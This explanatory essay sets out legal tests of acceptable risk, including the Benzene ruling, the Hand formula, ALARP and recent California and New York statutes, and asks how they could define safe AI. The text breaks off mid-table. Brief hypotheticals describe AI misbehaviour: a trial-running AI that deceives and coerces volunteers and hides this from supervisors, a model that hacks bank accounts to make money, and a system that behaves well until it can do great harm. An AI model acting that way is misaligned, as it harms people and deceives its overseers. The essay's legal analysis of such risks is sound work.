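# What legal tests of acceptable risk can offer a definition of safe AI

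## How the law uses the word "safe"

Legal tests of acceptable risk are the rules by which legislatures, regulators and courts decide whether a workplace, a machine or a medicine is safe enough. They allow some risk of harm, but differ in how much they allow, who has to prove what, and which evidence counts. A general-purpose AI model or system, which can do many kinds of task and has no single intended use, will do some harm in some uses. Anyone who wants to call one safe therefore also needs a rule for how much harm is acceptable.

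### The Benzene decision

The best-known American ruling on what "safe" means concerned benzene, a solvent and fuel ingredient that causes leukemia at high exposures. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets workplace standards, allowed 10 parts per million (ppm) of benzene in air, averaged over eight hours. In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm. OSHA had little evidence that exposure at 10 ppm caused leukemia. It relied on a general policy for carcinogens, which presumed that no exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise and set the limit as low as available technology allowed without ruining the industry financially. The oil industry's trade association challenged the new limit, and in 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, which lawyers call the Benzene case.

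The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets OSHA issue standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, took this to mean that OSHA must find a workplace unsafe before it can tighten a rule. A workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. "Safe", Stevens wrote, is not the equivalent of "risk-free". People drive cars and breathe city air at some risk, and few would call either activity unsafe.

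Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. But a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor that is 2% benzene. These figures differ by a factor of a million, which leaves a lot of room for dispute. The gap is smaller than it looks, though, because the first figure is for a single drink and the second is for regular exposure. Someone who took eight such drinks a day for seventy years would have a total risk of about one in 5,000.

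Stevens said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA needed a number and adopted the one in the ruling. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), the agency says its general policy since then has been to treat one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. It has left open whether smaller risks are also significant, and once suggested that a risk near six in a million could be.

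OSHA brought back the 1 ppm limit in its final rule, *Benzene* (1987), and this time the limit stayed in force. According to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in the industrial hygiene magazine The Synergist, OSHA's own analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm. The limit was lawful even though this is ten times the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA may act once it finds a significant risk, and how far it then goes depends on what is feasible. The Supreme Court's earlier Benzene ruling did not decide whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits, but in 1981 the Court upheld a cotton dust standard for which OSHA had not done so.

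Only four of the nine justices joined the ruling's passage on "safe" and "risk-free", and only three joined the passage with the two odds. The fifth vote against the limit came from Justice William Rehnquist, who thought that Congress had unconstitutionally left the choice of risk level to the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024) describes a "highly divided plurality decision", yet OSHA must still find a significant risk before it issues any permanent standard. OSHA restated this requirement in a 2025 notice on benzene. It has also used the requirement as a reason to remove rules. The law firm Haynes Boone reported in *OSHA Issues Wave of Rules One Final and 25 Proposed* that the agency proposed to drop a lighting standard because it does not reduce a significant risk.

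### Hazard, risk and the engineers' definition

OSHA lost the 1980 benzene case because it had proved a hazard but not a risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and nobody doubted that benzene was one. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For benzene, it depends on how much people breathe and for how long. Residual risk is the risk left after precautions, such as the ten deaths per 1,000 that OSHA still expected at 1 ppm. Showing that an AI model can write working attack code likewise establishes a hazard. Establishing the risk also requires estimating how often people will use the code and how much damage they will do with it, which is usually harder.

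This vocabulary comes from safety engineering. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) publish a joint guide for committees that write safety standards. In the first edition, they defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, though British regulators distinguish between them. This edition also warns that the public tends to hear "safe" as "protected from all hazards", and advises committees to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

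The guide's procedure for reaching tolerable risk has five steps:

1. Identify the likely users.
2. Identify the intended use and the misuse that one can reasonably foresee.
3. List the hazards.
4. Estimate and evaluate the risk from each.
5. Reduce any risk that is not tolerable until it is.

For general-purpose AI, the process stalls at step two, identifying the intended use. ISO and IEC define intended use by the information that comes with the product or, failing that, by "generally understood patterns of usage". An electric drill has only a few such uses, while a chatbot's include homework, tax advice, medical questions, computer code and company for lonely people.

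Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, applies the engineers' definition to AI almost unchanged. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Because this definition refers to use, a model has a level of risk only in a particular setting, with particular people and equipment around it. Habli considers risk analysis feasible, though challenging, for AI with one specific purpose. But developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid naming a purpose, so they don't know which use to analyze. The companies that later put a model to a particular use often cannot see enough of the model or its training data to estimate the likelihood of harm.

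Habli adds that no technical measurement can settle whether a risk is acceptable. That depends on who is asked and on the circumstances, and the people who would bear the risk, or representatives they trust, should help decide.

### Which harms count

Safety engineers have traditionally worried about injury to people and damage to property and the environment. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Fearnley and Habli argue that the word "safety" has come to cover much more than this in AI. They take the phrase "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the way words like "bullying" and "trauma" come to cover more over time. They say "safety" has crept sideways to new kinds of harm (discrimination, the erosion of democracy and human extinction) and downward to milder harms, such as poor emotional wellbeing among chatbot users.

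Fearnley and Habli do not call this a mistake. A wider concept of safety leads developers to look for harms they would otherwise miss and to specify which harms they claim to have dealt with. But they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word becomes too broad to be useful in practice. They cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine OSHA being responsible for preventing workplace discrimination as well as injuries.

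The choice of harms matters a good deal for a legal test. Courts have long experience with physical injury and property damage. Psychological harm is harder for them to handle, partly because, as Fearnley and Habli note, current laws and regulations do not define it. Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, so the law can address it only through rules that apply beforehand.

### Before release and after injury

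Under regulation and licensing, an authority sets conditions or withholds permission before a product reaches the public. The Benzene case is an example of regulation. No sick worker was suing, and the industry challenged OSHA's limit before the agency had enforced it.

Liability applies after an injury, when the injured person goes to court. The claim is usually for a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. In negligence, the most familiar tort, the defendant owed the injured person care and harmed them by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable despite having been careful. In all of these proceedings, one side carries the burden of proof, which means it must prove a disputed point or lose on it.

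After an injury, courts apply the reasonable-care standard, the consumer-expectation and risk-utility tests for defective designs, or the European Union's test of whether a product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. Rules that apply mainly before an injury include the British duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", numerical limits on risk, the United Kingdom's comparison of automated vehicles with a careful driver, and the EU AI Act's requirement that remaining risk be acceptable. The division is not exact. For example, American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, but the authorities found SeaWorld of Florida in breach of this duty after a whale attack.

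Judging safety beforehand requires prediction, and it is slow. Between 1981 and 2010, OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a standard, and 19 years in the worst case, according to a government audit cited by the Congressional Research Service. Few AI models stay in service for seven years. A court that judges afterwards knows who used the system, for what, and what happened, which is the context that is missing when a general-purpose model is released. But by then someone has been hurt, and the developer may have replaced the model. Habli observes that if nobody can explain how a model arrives at its outputs, it is hard to prevent harm in advance and hard to hold anyone accountable for it later.

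### Six questions for any test

Whoever writes or applies a legal test of safety has to settle six questions. The Benzene case shows what the answers can look like.

1. Safe for what use? The 1970 Act speaks of regular exposure over a whole working life, so OSHA had one pattern of use to work with. A general-purpose model has no equivalent.
2. Safe for whom? The 1978 limit did not cover more than 795,000 gas station employees. Among the workers it did cover, susceptibility varied so much that even industry witnesses agreed only a limit of zero would protect every one of them with certainty.
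3. Compared with what? Stevens looked to driving and city air, OSHA to the old limit and to the benzene that everyone breathes anyway. For AI the comparison might be a human professional, an earlier model, or no AI at all.
4. How much risk? The answer needs a unit. Industry testimony in the Benzene case put the toll at no more than two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, which sounds small. Over a 45-year working life it comes to roughly one in 2,000, within a factor of two of OSHA's later benchmark. Likewise, a one-in-a-billion harm per answer would be a daily event for a chatbot that gave a billion answers a day.
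5. Who decides? On this Stevens agreed with the dissenters. Evidence can establish the size of a risk, but whether that size is significant is largely a question of policy, and the agency answers it first.
6. Who must prove it? Stevens put the burden on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk at 10 ppm was more likely than not. For pesticides Congress had chosen the reverse: the manufacturer must establish that the product remains safe.

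The burden of proof decided the Benzene case, and it can do harm whichever side bears it. The old limit stayed in force while OSHA gathered the evidence it needed. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation of occupational exposure to benzene* estimates that between 1978 and 1987, 9,600 American workers were exposed to benzene at 1 to 10 ppm and another 370 at more than 10 ppm, and predicts additional leukemia deaths as a result. In 1989 OSHA tried to go faster with a single rule that lowered the limits for 212 substances and added limits for 164 more. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each substance. OSHA reported in 2014 that most of its limits still dated from 1971. An agency that had to prove significant risk separately for every use of a general-purpose AI model would have to make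 many more findings.

Justice Thurgood Marshall had warned of something like this in his dissent. He argued that an agency without good data would have to wait for deaths or pretend to know more than it did. Stevens replied that OSHA did not need scientific certainty. It could lean toward overprotection as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions, and it could require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit to learn whether the limit was too high. Such monitoring seems better suited than a fixed limit to a technology whose abilities keep changing.

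OSHA's way of putting the burden of proof on industry also had a problem. No study can show that a risk is exactly zero, so companies could never have met the agency's demand. The same reasoning might have extended to the 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens that the government's own research institute had listed. A developer who had to prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm would face the same impossible demand. A developer could at least try to prove that the risk stays below a stated level in stated uses.

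## Reasonable care: United States v. Carroll Towing (1947)

American negligence law requires anyone whose activities put other people or their property at risk to take reasonable care. This already applies to AI developers, without any agency having to write a rule first. "Reasonable" is vague, and the best-known attempt to make it precise comes from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a lawsuit over a sunken barge.

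### The barge and the formula

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside it. A tug, the *Carroll*, came to fetch a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug checked the *Anna C*'s mooring lines and then cast off a line that was in the tug's way. All six barges soon broke loose, and wind and tide carried them into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the attendant who lived aboard, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous evening and was still away 21 hours later.

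The men from the tug had been careless with the lines. The harder question in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) was whether the barge's owner was also at fault because the barge's attendant was missing. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, reviewed more than a dozen earlier cases and found no general rule. Courts had blamed a vessel whose attendant went ashore for breakfast but excused another whose attendant was gone all night.

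Hand thought there could be no general rule, because the owner's duty depended on three things that vary from case to case: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the injury it would then cause (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers call the Hand formula, an owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

P times L is the expected loss, meaning the average loss if the same situation arose many times. If a barge has a 1% chance of breaking loose on a given day and would do $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $500 a day. The owner should prevent this if doing so costs $20 a day, but need not if it costs $2,000 a day.

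Hand put no figures into the formula. He noted that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbor, and that the attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". But in wartime New York, tugs were constantly moving barges in and out during the short January days, and someone was likely to do it carelessly. The court held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. The court took the attendant's made-up story as evidence that he had no excuse. The owner recovered all of its losses from the collision but only two-thirds of those from the sinking.

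### A worked example: delaying a release

Hand's version of the formula is simplest when a precaution removes the whole risk. Most precautions only reduce it. An attendant on the *Anna C* would not have stopped the barges from breaking away, but he would have noticed the leak and called for help. The comparison is then between the cost of the precaution and the *reduction* in expected loss. If a precaution lowers the probability from P₀ to P₁, leaving it out is negligent when

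B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to delay the release of a finished model for six weeks of extra testing. The developer worries that criminals could use the model to break into hospital computers. The figures in this example are invented. The delay would cost $30 million in lost sales and staff time, and a serious attack would do $2 billion of damage to other people. The company's security team puts the chance of such an attack at 3% if the model is released now, and at 1% if the team first spends six weeks finding and fixing weaknesses in the safeguards.

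Testing would therefore cut the expected loss from $60 million to $20 million. That $40 million saving exceeds the $30 million cost of the testing, so releasing the model now would be negligent. If the team had instead put the chance at 1.2% without the testing and 0.4% with it, the saving would be only $16 million, and releasing now would be reasonable. Throughout the table, testing is assumed to remove two-thirds of the risk.

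| Chance of attack without testing | Chance with testing | Expected loss avoided | Is it negligent to skip a $30 million delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | $40 million | Yes |
| 2.25% | 0.75% | $30 million | Break-even |
| 1.2% | 0.4% | $16 million | No |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | $4 million | No |

Skipping the delay is negligent if the probability of an attack is above 2.25%. For a kind of attack that has never happened before, nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 1.2% chance, and estimates from people who study AI risk differ by much more than that. The loss is just as uncertain. If an attack would do $20 billion of damage instead of $2 billion, skipping the delay is negligent even in the bottom row.

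The formula also sets no upper limit on risk. A developer that does the testing and then releases the model still leaves a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss. If another six weeks of testing would only reduce the chance to 0.7%, the company would be spending $30 million to save $6 million, so it could stop testing. Under this test, acceptable risk is whatever remains after the developer has taken every precaution worth its cost. That risk can be large if nobody knows a good precaution, but it has to be very small if precautions are cheap. OSHA's figure of one death in 1,000 workers does not change with the availability or cost of precautions.

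The result can also depend on whether B includes the losses of users who wait six weeks for a useful product or only the developer's own costs. It can also depend on how heavily precautions are weighed against harm. Hand weighed a dollar of precaution equally against a dollar of expected harm, whereas British safety law excuses an omitted precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

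### Industry custom and small risks

A developer might answer that its competitors do no more testing than it does. Hand had dealt with this defense fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale blew up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, but the tugs' captains did not hear it because their own radios were not working and the company had not supplied any. Four other tows had taken shelter in Delaware Bay that day, after an earlier and milder forecast.

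Only one coastal line equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could say that it had followed normal practice. Hand replied that common practice is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but that courts make the final decision because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave tugs with long, clumsy tows a warning they could get in no other way. Hand went further than the case required when he wrote that some precautions are so important that even universal neglect is no excuse. Practice was mixed, so Hand only needed to find that the companies with radios were right and the others "too slack". Practice among AI developers is also mixed. If some run an inexpensive and useful test before release, the others cannot defend themselves by saying that it is not yet standard.

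Some risks are small enough to ignore. In August 1947 a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone outside her house in Cheetham Hill, near Manchester. It had travelled almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top stood about 17 feet above the pitch. Stone sued the cricket club. The evidence showed that about six balls had landed in the road in 38 years. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the club. Lord Porter accepted that the club knew a ball might reach the road, but said a remote possibility of injury was not enough for negligence. There had to be "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". Otherwise, nobody could drive a car or fly an airplane without being negligent.

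The evidence in *Bolton* was about how many balls were hit into the road per decade. The risk from any single ball bowled would have been far smaller, and the judges could have learned little from it about the danger to people in the road. Likewise, an AI developer should count the incidents it expects across all its users.

The club might have lost if it could have stopped the balls at no cost. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, decided in 1966, a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour because someone had failed to close a valve. Sparks from welding set light to cotton debris in the oil, and the fire destroyed boats and a wharf. This kind of oil catches fire on water only in very exceptional circumstances, but the Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Australia, still found the ship's operators negligent. Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable person neglects a small risk only for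 "some valid reason", such as the considerable expense of removing it. The operators had no such reason, since spilling the oil was a crime and wasted money.

In Hand's terms, B was zero or less, so any real risk outweighed it. Lord Reid still held that nobody has to guard against a danger that a reasonable person would dismiss as far-fetched. A developer that knows of a rare but dangerous flaw in its model, and could fix it in an afternoon, is in much the same position as the ship's engineer.

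### What the injured person must prove

Courts rarely do calculations like the ones above. Hand offered the algebra as something that would "possibly" make the idea clearer. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he wrote that the burden of care was the only one of the three quantities that anyone could estimate in numbers, and often not even that. Judges usually tell American juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the judge decides what duty the defendant owed and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it. The formula is therefore better as an account of which factors matter than as a description of how courts decide cases.

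The injured person must prove both the breach and that it caused the injury. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge owner recovered its collision damages in full, because the tug's men would have ignored the attendant even if he had been aboard and protested about the lines. The missing radios in *The T.J. Hooper* mattered because one of the captains testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard such a forecast.

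Causation may be much harder to prove against an AI developer. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company developed it. Even if she does, the developer may be only one of several companies that contributed to the theft, along with the firm that adapted the model and the firm that sold access to it.

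### Negligence and frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Van der Merwe and colleagues think its developers already have considerable exposure under ordinary negligence law, and describe three situations in which a developer could plausibly be liable:

- Researchers testing a model get it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines.
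- A user tells a model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts.
- A company releases a model without evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

The third situation raises an old question about responsibility for other people's crimes. Courts often don't hold a defendant liable if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies would have trouble arguing this, because many of them have publicly warned about misuse. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for misuse that everyone could foresee. The fifty states could end up with quite different rules for AI. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in May 2024, there were few if any rulings on developers of general-purpose models. People who have since sued over chatbots have alleged both negligence and product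 defects.

A claimant also has to name the precaution that the developer should have taken. In *The T.J. Hooper* this was easy, since radios were on sale and a competitor used them. For frontier AI it may be the hardest part of the case. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article by Weil, says that the claimant must identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury, and that under current law "don't build the system" does not qualify. If a developer uses every known safety method and its model still does serious damage, the claimant may have no precaution to name. Negligence law is therefore an odd way to define "safe", because it can treat a system as acceptably risky when nobody knows how to make it safer.

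Negligence law can also discourage a company from looking for risks, because a developer that investigates and records what its model might do creates evidence that a claimant can later use against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or could treat such records as evidence of care.

The size of the loss also matters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it no more reason to avoid a $500 billion disaster than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Insurance helps, but Weil told Filan that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. Filan calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million per life, a figure American regulators use. For larger disasters, L in the developer's own calculation stops at what the developer can lose, even though the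 loss to everyone else is greater.

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should support regulation and cannot replace it. Weil disagrees.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to their article, Weil starts from an externality, meaning that a developer gets the profits from a risky release while strangers bear much of the risk. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would weigh that harm as if it were its own.

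Weil's first proposal is strict liability, which American courts already apply to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It.*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A court could classify the training and release of unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, or a legislature could do so by statute.

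In the worked example, a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss remains after the developer's six weeks of testing. Under negligence law the developer can expect to pay nothing for this risk, provided no other worthwhile precaution was available, but under strict liability it faces an expected bill of $20 million. That gives the developer a reason to look for new precautions or wait until someone invents them, and not to release the model at all if it would earn less than $20 million. Strict liability also means that the claimant no longer has to name an omitted precaution, and the court no longer has to decide what reasonable care means in a very technical field.

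Courts probably would not treat AI as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts are generally hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts also consider an activity's value to society, which many people think is high for AI. And they usually stop applying strict liability to a manufacturer once it no longer controls the dangerous object. A developer that runs its model on its own servers arguably still has control of it, but a developer that publishes the model for anyone to download does not. Comparing AI to dynamite is also awkward, because people agree on what dynamite does but not on what AI does.

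### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Strict liability alone does not address losses too large for a developer to pay. Weil's second proposal is punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the injured person lost. If a developer's system did limited harm but could easily have done much more, the developer would also pay for the disaster it had risked.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top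 of the $100,000.

This calculation makes the developer bear the full $2 billion only if an incident like this one was certain to happen. If the developer thought the chance was one in ten, its expected payment would be $200 million. To raise the expected payment to $2 billion, the award would have to be $20 billion, which is more than insurers will usually cover.

Present law would not allow even the smaller award. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages, which they do by a factor of 200 in Weil's example. There is also no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks state courts have the power to make these changes, but that legislatures are more likely to make them.

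The third proposal is compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous models. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer sold it a policy or investors put up the money instead. The full article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also discusses paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Weil was still arguing for strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in February 2026, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk.

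### Objections and replies

One objection is that a jury cannot tell whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or 0.002%, a difference that would turn $2 billion into $20 million. Weil admits the problem is formidable but replies that regulators face it too. They need some idea of the risk to decide how strict a safety rule should be, and they have to guess before anything has gone wrong, while a jury will at least have seen how the system failed. Weil told Filan that juries need not be accurate in each case as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the payment they expect. This is a fair reply, but large errors still matter if only a handful of cases reach a verdict, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable claims settle first.

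Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry about innovation. AI benefits many people who never pay the developer, so a company that is liable for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit will innovate too little. Weil answers that governments can subsidize useful research directly, and that excusing companies from liability for the harm they cause is a badly targeted subsidy. This answer works better for research that a government can identify in advance than for the scattered everyday benefits of a general-purpose model.

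Liability also fails to deter developers who don't expect to pay, and those most eager to release a model may be the ones who most underestimate its dangers. Here Weil relies on insurers to be more cautious than their customers. But they would have to price risks that have no history, and van der Merwe and colleagues think insurers might find some of these impossible to cover.

Weil concedes most to the objection about "warning shots", smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. Courts can award punitive damages only if such accidents happen. If a dangerous system behaved well until it could do enormous harm, there would be no clinical trial lawsuit and no award. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the chance of the large one. In the comments on the summary, Weil proposes to address this second problem by making the award depend on how much preventing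 the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. The first problem has no comparable fix. Weil does not think a world without warning shots is likely, but accepts that it might need other policies.

Some harms are outside tort law. Election interference rarely gives any one person a claim for damages, and no one could sue a developer for publishing a model that helped a competitor catch up and put pressure on a third company to cut corners. Weil accepts a role for regulation in such cases.

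### Reasonable care in statute

Legislators in California and New York have tried to write rules for frontier developers in advance. The first major attempt, SB 1047, used the language of negligence. The bill, by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill also required reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, and the state attorney general could have sued.

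An earlier draft of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. The legislature changed this to "reasonable care" in August 2024, after developers objected. Neither standard included a numerical threshold. The bill defined how severe a harm had to be, but would have left courts to decide what probability of harm was too high, as they do in negligence cases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

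California's next law, SB 53, dropped the duty of care and mainly requires disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the same computing threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does if the model has them. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

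New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the 2026 amendments removed the prohibition. The amended act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

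Neither law sets a level of acceptable risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition specifies L but not P. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so a company that published a lax framework and kept to it could comply.

Both laws may still matter in an ordinary negligence case, because courts often treat a breach of a safety statute, or a failure to follow industry practice, as strong evidence of carelessness. A claimant who shows that a developer skipped a test it had promised in its own framework has identified the omitted precaution and only has to prove causation.

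## As low as reasonably practicable: Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949)

British safety law also compares precautions with risk, but it presumes that an employer should take a precaution unless the employer proves otherwise. The test comes from a lawsuit over the death of a coal miner.

### The unsupported road

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large amount of material fell from its side and killed him. The side was very hard clay, with no timber or lining to hold it up. The clay contained a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the material next to it, in this case a fossilized tree.

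The defendant was the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's coal mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. If a road was not secure, the owner was liable unless it could prove that preventing the fault was not "reasonably practicable". The Board said the sides had seemed strong and firm. It argued that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost far too much.

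The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board. The Board only had to support the roads that needed it, but it had never worked out which ones did. According to the summary in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Board's officials had not considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads had artificial support.

Lord Justice Asquith said that the Board, before the accident, should have weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". A mine owner has a defense only if it shows "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

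Learned Hand had compared the same two quantities in New York two years earlier. Hand's formula, though, gives them equal weight, and the injured person has to prove that the precaution was worth its cost. Under Asquith's test, the owner may leave out a precaution only if it proves that

B > k × (P₀ − P₁) × L

B is the burden of the precaution and (P₀ − P₁) × L is the reduction in expected loss, as before. The new term k is the disproportion factor. It is greater than 1, but Asquith did not give it a value.

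Parliament used "reasonably practicable" again in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which protects the public as well as workers and makes breaches a crime. Elliott and Appleby explain in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that in a prosecution, the authorities first establish that people faced a risk. The employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to reduce that risk. Risk specialists call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". More than 650 people a year were dying at work in Britain when the Act became law, and fewer than 200 when Elliott and Appleby wrote. They give the Act some of the credit, but say other social and economic trends may have helped.

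### How inspectors decide

Staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, can settle the great majority of cases by looking at good practice, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. They rarely start with a calculation. If a company does what HSE recognizes as good practice for its kind of work, its risks are usually ALARP.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines "good practice" as the standards that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law. They include approved codes of practice, HSE's own guidance, ISO standards, guidance from trade bodies, and sometimes unwritten but well-established industry practices. Approved codes have a special legal status. If a company on trial did not follow the relevant code, the court will find it at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

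Good practice is a minimum, and it is usually lower than "best practice". HSE tells its staff not to enforce a higher standard just because a few employers have adopted it. Hand went further in *The T.J. Hooper*, where he relied partly on one shipping line's use of radios to rule against the owners of tugs that had none. A British inspector would not require radios until HSE had evaluated them and recognized them as good practice.

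Some work is too new or too complex for good practice alone to settle what a company must do. The company should then follow whatever good practice does apply and ask what else it could do. It must take each further measure unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Common sense is often enough to decide this. In HSE's extreme examples, it is obvious that £1 million is out of proportion for saving five workers from bruised knees but not for preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

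Cost-benefit analysis comes last, for cases that remain unclear. A company cannot use it as its whole argument or to get around good practice. Where an accident could hurt many people at once, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is improbable. That seems wise for AI, where estimates of small probabilities are especially unreliable.

A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still kill someone. The Health and Safety Executive calls this "an uncomfortable thought" but sees stopping the activity as the only way to remove the risk entirely.

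### A worked example: the chemical plant

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry group's copy of an HSE draft, uses the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. In 2003 prices, HSE valued preventing a death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight injury at £11,000.

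| Harm | Number × value | Multiplied by 1/100,000 per year and 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 × £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
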